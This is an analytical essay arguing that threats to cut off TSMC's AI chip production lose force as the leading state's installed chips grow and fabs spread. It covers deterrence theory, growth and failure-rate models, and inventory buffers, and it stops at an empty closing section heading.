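# How threats against AI chip factories lose force as installed chips and production capacity grow

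## The threat to chip factories and the argument that it is losing force

Nearly every chip that trains or runs advanced AI comes from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of them in Taiwan. A state able to stop that production can threaten any country whose strength depends on AI, even one much more powerful than itself. Writers on strategy have discussed such threats since 2000, first in connection with the defence of Taiwan and lately because of the contest over AI between the United States and China. A more recent argument is that the threat loses force over time, because the country that is ahead keeps adding to the chips it owns while factories open outside Taiwan.

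In that argument, the leader is the state ahead in AI, currently the United States, and the threatening state is a weaker one that uses the possible loss of chip production to influence it. Leverage is the power to change the leader's behaviour through the prospect of harm it wants to avoid. A cut-off is a sudden stop in the supply of new AI chips from the threatened factories, whether the cause is a war, an earthquake or something else.

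### How an AI chip comes about

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that AI requires, many of them at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples. Most companies that design these chips own no factory that could make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Huawei, which American export controls have shut out of TSMC, relies on a separate supply chain.

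TSMC makes the processor in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin discs of silicon (wafers). In the central step, lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer. The light hardens or softens the coating, and after a wash, a corrosive chemical etches the pattern into the silicon. The fab repeats this layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

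A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. Three firms make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 it accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. The memory goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies (single pieces cut from a wafer) into one AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets the dies side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The whole process takes months even when nothing goes wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* dates the making of the processor dies to roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and the packaging to roughly 8. The finished chips go to data centres, where each draws about 1,000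 watts at full load.

The supply chain runs through several countries, and Taiwan dominates the fabs and the packaging. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that the island makes only about a fifth of the world's chips but has 90 to 92 per cent of the most advanced capacity for logic chips, which perform calculations. Much of that capacity serves phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. A cut-off would therefore affect far more than AI.

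Money and accumulated skill explain most of the concentration. A lithography machine can cost over $300 million, and a company must keep many of them busy to earn that back. TSMC does so by making chips for any firm, including firms that compete with one another. The Wisconsin School of Business' *TSMC’s Silicon Shield* describes how TSMC also pays for new lines with the profits from older ones whose cost it has already written off. Intel, once the dominant manufacturer, mainly made its own products and turned down a contract to make iPhone chips. American fabs made 37 per cent of the world's chips in 1990 and 13 per cent by 2010. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the concentration will persist for the foreseeable future because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

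### From the silicon shield to the broken nest

The earliest writing on the subject held that the factories gave Taiwan leverage. In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison coined the phrase "silicon shield". According to Asia Times, he argued that the United States would defend the island to protect its supply of information technology, just as it had expelled Iraqi forces from Kuwait's oil fields in 1991. A later version holds that China will not attack because an attack would interrupt the supply of chips on which its own economy depends. In both versions, other countries' need for the factories protects Taiwan without it having to threaten anyone.

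The Taipei Times (2021) reported that observers had come to see the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan more as a provocation to China than as a deterrent. It also warned that the world would have less of a stake in Taiwan's fate once the island was no longer so central to the chip supply.

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article published the same month in the US Army War College's quarterly, proposed turning the shield into an explicit threat. McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still rely on deterrence by denial, which means persuading Beijing that an invasion would fail. They argued instead for deterrence by punishment, which means persuading Beijing that an invasion would leave China worse off even if it succeeded. They proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that Beijing would gain the island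 but lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

The proposal's weak point is credibility, as McKinney and Harris recognized. Once an invasion is under way, a government gains nothing by wrecking its country's main industry, and Beijing can work that out in advance. They therefore suggested making the response automatic. They also conceded that no single punishment would be enough, and combined the threat to the factories with sanctions, local resistance and reassurance to China about Taiwan's status.

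Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, took the idea further in March 2023. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) reports an interview in which he said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. He said of the plants after an invasion, "I can't imagine they'd be intact," and drew a comparison with Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. He worried that owning the plants would give China control of the world economy. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, had already responded to that fear in October 2022, saying that China would not be able to run captured fabs.

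The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, a May 2023 reply, rejected both the article and O'Brien's remarks. It argued that China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be as strong if the island were poor and agrarian, so a leadership ready to go to war would already have accepted the economic loss. It also argued that talk of destroying the fabs would supply Chinese propaganda and weaken Taiwanese morale. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, answered that the age of the wish does not matter. He argued that China has wanted the island for 75 years but has not invaded because it stood to lose more than it would gain, and that chips now affect that balance. McKinney is right about the logic of deterrence, but that logic does not show how much chips matter to China's decision.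 His evidence on that point is thin, consisting of a handful of Chinese commentators who have written about TSMC as a prize.

### When the threat points at the leader

All these proposals aim at China, but the same concentration of chip production exposes the United States, and China could exploit it with missiles. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that if only the United States had AI that conferred an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of operation. He therefore wants China to go on depending on TSMC. Export controls reduce that dependence. As McKinney points out, the more chips China loses access to in peacetime, the smaller the shock to China when the supply stops altogether. Taiwan therefore gets less protection from China's need for its chips, and Beijing has less to lose from threatening the factories that supply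 the leader in AI.

A third state with nuclear arms, far from Taiwan and with no claim on it, might attempt something similar. Its arsenal would matter mostly because it would make the leader hesitate to retaliate. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on LessWrong, lists a semiconductor industry and the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack among the ways weaker states could keep leverage during the rise of advanced AI.

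The best-known general account of such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines MAIM as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and hold that it already describes the position of the AI powers. MAIM chiefly concerns AI projects and the data centres that house them, whereas a threat to chip factories affects the supply of future chips and leaves existing data centres running. The paper also advises states to make AI chips at home to avoid the risks around Taiwan. A leading state that took this advice would remove the threat to its chip supply but would still face the threat to its data centres.

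A threatening state's chances depend heavily on what it wants. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make the opponent act. "Do not use AI to disarm us, or the chips stop" is a deterrent threat. "Slow your AI programme down" and "give us access to it" are compellent ones. A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait for the opponent to move first. To compel, it must make the first move itself, set a deadline, say how much compliance is enough, and convince the victim that the pressure will then end and not return with a further demand.

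Compellence works best with pressure that the threatener can keep applying until the other side gives way. Schelling's example is from June 1945, when French troops refused to leave a part of northern Italy and President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until they withdrew. A chip supplier can likewise withhold chips until the other side complies, then resume deliveries. Destroying a fab is more like his example of a man with a large bomb, whose threat is not believable until he throws it, and by then he has already done the damage.

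Schelling wrote of the deadline in a compellent threat: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." A leader that needs new chips less each year has a reason to stall. Deterrence has no deadline but must hold indefinitely, so it weakens even more if the thing under threat is losing value.

### Three conditions and five premises

Whether such a threat gives any leverage at all depends on more than the importance of the factories. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, sets three conditions for a middle power that wants to influence a leading one:

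- It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation, at least for as long as it matters.

Dylan tested the idea on ASML, about as strong a case as a middle power could have, by interviewing former officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks. In those talks, Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's machines to China. The interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. No former American official named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back harsher measures.

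The possible threateners have trouble with different conditions. Taiwan would give up its own leading industry and strain relations with its protector, so it has trouble with both the comparison of losses and retaliation. China's losses shrink as export controls tighten. A distant nuclear state might withstand retaliation best, though it would also suffer from the damage to the world economy.

The argument that the leverage is temporary consists of five premises:

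1. The leader can run on chips it already has. A cut-off stops new chips and leaves the installed base, meaning all AI chips in working order in data centres. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025.
2. Those chips last for years, so the installed base shrinks slowly when no replacements arrive.
3. Production is spreading. TSMC is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which a cut-off in Taiwan would not stop directly.
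4. AI will speed up rebuilding, so that lost capacity returns sooner than past experience of building fabs would suggest.
5. After a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome any opposition from other states, the threat no longer matters.

It follows from these that the window is closing. The window is the period in which a threatened cut-off would harm the leader enough to change its behaviour. The harm is partly economic and partly a delay in reaching a given level of AI because the new chips did not come.

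The five premises affect different conditions. Installed chips and their long life reduce what the leader would lose, while new fabs and faster rebuilding make the factories easier to replace. A decisive advantage would mainly destroy the threatening state's ability to withstand retaliation. The premises don't all have to be true. A large installed base helps little if the chips wear out quickly, so the first two premises must hold together, but new fabs abroad could end the threat's force even if old chips failed early. A decisive advantage requires neither a durable installed base nor new fabs, provided the leader gains it before anyone carries out the threat.

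## Installed chips and new chips: what a cut-off takes away

The first premise is literally true, since the leader can run on the chips it already has. But American companies expect to have far more computing power next year than they have now, and a cut-off takes away that growth. The harm therefore depends on how fast the installed base would otherwise have grown.

### How many chips there are

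Epoch AI measures the installed base in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips, because a new chip can do more than ten times the work of an old one. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of operations per second on eight-bit numbers by the H100's. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, and the older TPU v5e counts as about 0.2.

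According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. Its *AI chips* page gives the latest growth figure as a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity in a year. Sales up to the end of September 2025 came to about 16 million H100-equivalents, so growth at that rate implies about 42 million a year later.

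Quarterly sales lead to the same result. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of a total of about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, buyers received another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, and the cumulative total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. The two results are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other because both start from similar sales estimates. About 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so the United States has about 30 million of the 42 million.

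Growth in the stock of installed chips has slowed somewhat. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock tripled in 2025, and the latest estimate is 2.6-fold a year. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown much more slowly since. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Later sales are consistent with a lull. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. The new generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

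All these totals are uncertain. Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers most of them from revenue and average prices, and in most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data compares its model with figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave in late 2025. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the following generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI has less confidence in its figures for other designers, which are less well documented than Nvidia, and least in those for Amazon.

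The H100-equivalent also measures only a chip's theoretical peak computing speed, ignoring memory and the connections between chips, which often determine how fast a model can run. When Epoch AI took those into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for plain computing capacity. H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful new chips are and how much losing them would hurt.

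### What happens when supply stops

In a simple model, the leader has an installed base K on the day of the cut-off, and with normal supply that base would grow by a factor of G each year, reaching K × Gᵗ after t years. If supply stops completely and no chip fails, the leader still has K, which is 1/Gᵗ of the computing power it would have had.

| Yearly growth (G) | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
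|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 1.3 | 88% | 77% | 59% | 46% |

The result does not depend on K, the installed base. At threefold annual growth, a cut-off leaves a leader with a third of the chips it would have had after a year, whether it starts with one million H100-equivalents or 100 million. The absolute shortfall rises with the base. A leader that starts with 20 million ends the year 40 million short, and one that starts with 60 million ends it 120 million short. Accumulating chips therefore does not by itself weaken the threat, and the first premise fails in its simplest form.

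Most chips in a fast-growing installed base are new. If the base triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old and eight-ninths is less than two years old. Even if the leader has bought chips for a decade, nearly all its computing power comes from the last two years of deliveries, and a cut-off would stop deliveries for the next two.

The model leaves out fabs outside the threatened area, which would keep some supply coming, and better software, which would get more out of every chip. But it also leaves out chip failures, which would reduce K. The result also depends on the unit. If the relevant measure is the capacity to run agents, and that keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the leader is left with only 22 per cent after one year.

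Slower growth does weaken the threat, as the last row of the table shows, and there is good reason to expect growth to slow eventually. Epoch AI expects world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Such spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. It cannot keep growing by 70 per cent a year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

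If spending stops growing after 2026, yearly additions would still grow 1.3-fold a year, because chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and end the year with 53 million, they would add 43 million in 2027, and the installed total would grow 1.8-fold. That growth would slow to about 1.4-fold by 2030 and keep falling towards 1.3-fold. A year-long cut-off would leave the leader with about 55 per cent of its expected computing power if it began at the start of 2027, and about 70 per cent if it began at the start of 2030.

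If chip production levels off, new chips become a shrinking share of the installed base, and a cut-off takes away less. Current figures suggest that production is still growing. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and Shilov gives $390 billion for the following quarter.

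### The level the leader needs

A cut-off can also lose its force while growth is still fast, if the leader already has enough chips for what it wants to do. Let R be the computing power that its goal requires. With normal supply, the leader reaches R in log(R/K) / log G years. If R is nine times K and the base triples every year, this takes two years. Until then the leader depends on new chips, so a threat to stop them still has force.

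Suppose a leader has 30 million H100-equivalents, triples that stock every year and needs 270 million to reach its goal. Without a cut-off, it gets there in two years. If a two-year cut-off begins today, the leader still has 30 million when supply resumes. If its stock then triples every year as before, it reaches 270 million four years from now, two years late. If the same cut-off begins two years from now, the leader already has 270 million, so the cut-off doesn't delay this goal.

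In this model, a cut-off delays the leader by its full length if it begins before the base reaches R, and by nothing after that. A two-year cut-off that began after one year, when the leader had 90 million, would still delay the leader by two years. But the gap that the leader would have to close by other means shrinks over time. Today it would need nine times its computing power, a year from now three times, and a month before the goal only about 10 per cent more. It could find 10 per cent in its warehouses or by moving chips from other work, but not a factor of nine. Leverage therefore declines as the leader nears the goal, even though the delay in the model stays the same almost to the end.

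The weak point of this argument is R, because nobody knows its value for the goals that matter most. R is known for some past goals, and the leader passed it long ago. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that a company with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. A cut-off could no longer keep the United States from training another GPT-4, but each new model has raised the level the companies aim for. There is no fixed level in sight for business use either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

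If the leader's goal is to stay ahead of a particular rival, R depends on what the rival has. At the end of 2025 the United States had about seven times China's computing power, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents compared with 2 million. If the American total stopped growing while China's grew 2.6-fold a year, China would catch up in about two years. But a cut-off in Taiwan would also stop Taiwanese-made chips from reaching China, leaving it with only its own production. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If its output grew 2.5-fold a year and China got no other chips, catching up would take a little over three years. If China's total computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year, it would take more than seven.

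For this goal, a larger installed base does protect the leader, because a rival needs longer to catch up, but the protection lasts only a few years. A threat to stop the fabs for six months would have little effect on the race with China, while a five-year stop might decide it.

### The chips already on their way

If the fabs stopped, several stocks of finished and unfinished chips would delay the harm to data centres by some months. Late in 2025 the world bought about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month, which is the benchmark used here.

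The largest stock is chips that buyers have received or paid for but not yet switched on. At the end of 2025, this stock was between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents, or about three to five months of supply. The evidence on installation times is mixed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to first income, but by late 2025 it said this took weeks. Nvidia often sells to server makers and may record the sale before the final owner receives anything, so the total lag from sale to use is longer than CoreWeave's figures.

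Other chips are still in production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that a finished processor wafer leaves the fab about 10 weeks before the chip is sold. On that assumption, about 10 weeks' worth of chips have left the fab but not reached a customer at any given time. If the fabs stopped but the packaging plants kept running, nearly all of these chips could still be finished and used. If packaging in Taiwan stopped as well, the unfinished chips there would be stuck.

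Nvidia's accounts offer a second view of much the same stock. In January 2026 the company held finished goods worth $8.8 billion at cost, another $8.8 billion of goods in process, and $3.8 billion of raw materials, for which Epoch AI takes memory to be the main item. The goods that it sold in the next quarter had cost it $20.5 billion. The inventory therefore covered a little over three months of sales, including 1.3 months of finished products. (The accounts also cover gaming and networking products, so the figures for AI chips are approximate.)

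The finished goods included about 700,000 H200s (a later version of the H100) that Nvidia reportedly meant to sell in China once exports were allowed. In an emergency the leader could keep them at home, but they amount to only about two weeks of world supply.

By July 2026 the inventory had risen by almost half, to $31.6 billion. Sales had also risen, so at the next quarter's rate the larger inventory still covered little more than three months. This kind of inventory grows with the business and does not accumulate into a reserve. Nvidia's commitments to buy chips from suppliers provide no buffer, because they are worth little if nobody can make the chips.

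| Stock | Months of supply | Use in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but not yet running | 3 to 5 | All of it |
| Finished products at Nvidia | 1.3 | Whatever is outside the affected area |
| Nvidia's goods in process | 1.3 | Only what the remaining plants can finish |
| Nvidia's raw materials, mainly memory | 0.6 | None without processors |

The usable buffer would last between four and eight months. With a six-month buffer and 2.6-fold annual growth, a one-year cut-off leaves the leader with 62 per cent of its expected computing power, compared with 38 per cent without a buffer. After two years the figures are 24 and 15 per cent. The buffers would offset most of the effect of a short interruption but little of the effect of a long one.

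A government could add a deliberate stockpile, but it would be expensive and would hold back chips that companies could use immediately. Nvidia's data centre customers spent $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so a six-month reserve of its products alone would cost about $215 billion. Because the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, a stored chip would lose roughly a quarter of its value each year. And while supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a reserve that covers six months today would cover less than two and a half months a year from now.

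Storing processor dies would be much cheaper than storing finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H200, which sold for around $25,000 in 2025, cost about $3,500 to make, and memory accounts for much of the cost of such chips. The four largest American designers need only a small part of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, but in 2025 they used 87 per cent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. TSMC could therefore have made extra dies for a reserve more easily than anyone could have packaged them. The reserve would help only a leader with packaging plants and memory outside the threatened area.

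### Chips or electric power

A shortage of electricity would create another stockpile. If chips arrive faster than data centres can power them, the surplus is stored, and a cut-off at first takes away only chips that data centres would have lacked the power to run.

In 2025 the supply of chips limited new AI computing capacity. Packaging was the tightest step at the start of the year, when the four designers used 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the limit. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that he had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry. Memory still seemed to be the limit in the summer of 2026, when it made up most of Nvidia's new purchase commitments. CoreWeave's shorter installation times also suggest that power was not delaying most deliveries, at least for that company.

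Power has become a more serious limit during 2026. Nvidia called securing "land, power and shell" (the building itself) the "next critical phase" of construction. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion to support a site in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI, and it expects the first part to be ready in its 2029 financial year. Nvidia must expect power to limit its sales if it is taking on such a risk to help customers plug in its chips. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, but this does not show whether processors or power are scarce, because a shortage of either would raise the price.

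Chips were probably still scarcer than power in late 2026, but power may become the scarcer input within a few years. The lag between sale and operation would then grow. Suppose makers deliver 12 million H100-equivalents a quarter and data centres can power only 9 million. After a year, 12 million H100-equivalents would be waiting, enough to continue installation at that pace for four months without new deliveries.

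A leader short of electricity would still lose something in a cut-off, because new chips do more work with the same electricity. Chip efficiency improves by about 40 per cent a year, so a leader that replaced all its chips every year would increase its computing power 1.4-fold annually even if its power supply did not grow. A one-year cut-off would leave it with about 71 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. In practice, the leader would probably replace its chips less often and so lose less.

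## How long AI chips last when they cannot be replaced

A leader can rely on its installed chips during a cut-off only while they keep working. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data centre chip at three to six years. If every chip broke by the age of six, a six-year cut-off would leave the leader with no working chips. But "lifespan" can mean three different things, and a cut-off affects each differently.

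A chip's physical life ends when it fails and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when newer chips do the same work so cheaply that the old one no longer earns enough to cover the cost of its electricity and data centre space. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts.

Operators often retire chips that still work. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that it could have kept running, but the money and upkeep were better spent on its successor, Summit. Commercial clouds also retire working chips. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after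 eight.

### What the accounts assume

The big buyers write off their servers over five or six years, according to figures from their latest annual reports collected in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026). The reports do not list AI chips separately from other servers.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some equipment | Raised from 5 to 6 in 2024, cut back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
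| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2023 |

Longer depreciation periods raise reported profits because they spread the cost over more years. Meta (2025) expected its longer period to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. At the same time, Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment because AI technology was changing faster, and its depreciation rose by $1.4 billion.

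In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating the lives of their equipment, and estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, found the companies' estimates reasonable. Under accounting rules, useful life is how long a particular company expects to use the equipment, so two companies can assign different lives to the same type of server and both be right. A company that guesses too high must later correct the error in public, as Amazon did when it took charges of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

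The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replied that old chips can still work without the accounting being right. More important for the effect of a cut-off, Burry could be right about profits and the chips could still run for a decade. His complaint is about how quickly chips lose value as better ones arrive, and a cut-off would stop the supply of better ones.

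### Old chips in a shortage

An old chip becomes uneconomic mainly because newer chips are more efficient. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of the older A100 and does five times the work. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity would therefore like to replace every A100, but will keep them if no B100s are on sale.

Electricity alone rarely makes a chip unprofitable. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs about 14 cents an hour.

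The rent is many times higher. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an hour on an H100 cost $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn in early September 2026, 22 per cent more than a month earlier. The chip had been on the market for four years, but companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were renting old ones instead.

These rental prices are volatile and depend on who measures them. In mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). H100 rents were rising again in the last week of November, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows. Even at the October transaction price, an H100 rented out around the clock brings in about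 $24,000 a year, close to what Nvidia charged for a new one.

New chips were scarce in 2026, but they were arriving in record numbers. A cut-off would make the shortage much worse, and old chips would probably gain value unless the same crisis caused a slump in demand for AI. Either way, few owners would switch off working chips they could not replace, so physical failure would determine how long the chips stayed in use.

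### How often chips fail for good

According to a widely repeated claim, AI chips last at most three years under heavy use. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* helped to spread it. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which quoted an unnamed Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview. Google and Amazon have made public statements that contradict the claim. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip introduced in 2020. Both companies have an interest in making their equipment look durable, but the evidence for the three-year limit is even weaker.

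The most quoted figure on AI chip failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty memory another 72. Those 220 interruptions correspond to about 9 a year for every 100 chips, which Tom's Hardware presented as an annual failure rate of 9 per cent.

As Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions to its work, and most of the chips involved went back into service. Nvidia's recent chips have spare rows of memory that can replace bad ones, so the job can restart. Many other faults clear after a reset or a server reboot. A very large cluster can therefore stop frequently while losing few chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or about 17,500 a year. The paper also warns against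 counting machines that operators take out of service, because operators often remove machines that are merely slow or look suspicious.

Permanent losses are much rarer where anyone has counted them. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025) followed 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, for 855 days. The average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. Zeoli reports that Delta's operators physically replaced six cards in total, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s.

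These rates imply only four dead A100s and two dead H100s. With so few failures, the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Delta also uses its chips less heavily than a commercial data centre would. Cui and colleagues found that the A100s were busy about half the time and the newly installed H100s only a fifth of the time.

Two older supercomputers at Oak Ridge add evidence from longer use:

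- Summit ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them ever reported an uncorrectable memory error. This is less reassuring than it looks, because Cui and colleagues found memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip.
- Titan's operators tracked how long individual GPUs survived. In the best-cooled part of the machine, over 95 per cent were still working after three years. After six years, the share there ranged from above 90 per cent in the coolest positions to somewhat over 60 per cent in the warmest, which is equivalent to losing between 2 and 8 per cent a year.

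*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the highest figure, IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI data centres. These were hardware failures of all kinds, and many needed a repair by the vendor. If nobody could make those repairs, losses would reach 22 to 46 per cent a year. How long a fleet lasts in a cut-off therefore depends heavily on whether its owners can still repair it.

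### The decay of a fleet without replacements

If a constant share *f* of the chips fails for good each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

| Permanent losses per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% | 7.3 years |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 4.3 years |

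All three rates are cautious, since about 97 per cent or more of the chips would remain after three years at the failure rates counted on Delta. The 5 per cent rate allows for heavier use. The 9 per cent rate treats every GPU or memory fault in Meta's training run as a dead chip, and the 15 per cent rate adds a large allowance for ageing and missing spare parts.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes a constant failure rate, when old chips probably fail more often than young ones. No large fleet of H100s or newer chips has yet reached the age of six. However, most of a fast-growing installed base is less than two years old when a cut-off begins. Three years into a cut-off, those chips would still be under five, an age that Titan's and Summit's chips reached in large numbers. The evidence does not cover a cut-off of six years or more.

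A dead chip can also leave working chips unused. Nvidia now sells most of its AI chips in racks of 72 that work as one unit. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that when a training job needs groups of 64 linked chips, having 0.1 per cent of the chips out of order reduces the usable fleet to 94 per cent. If 5 per cent of chips failed at random, only about 4 per cent of such groups would still be complete. Owners would have to move working chips between racks to complete groups, or use software that can work around missing chips, as the paper proposes. Running a finished model usually takes smaller groups, so failures would disrupt it less than training.

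### Repairs, spares and gentler use

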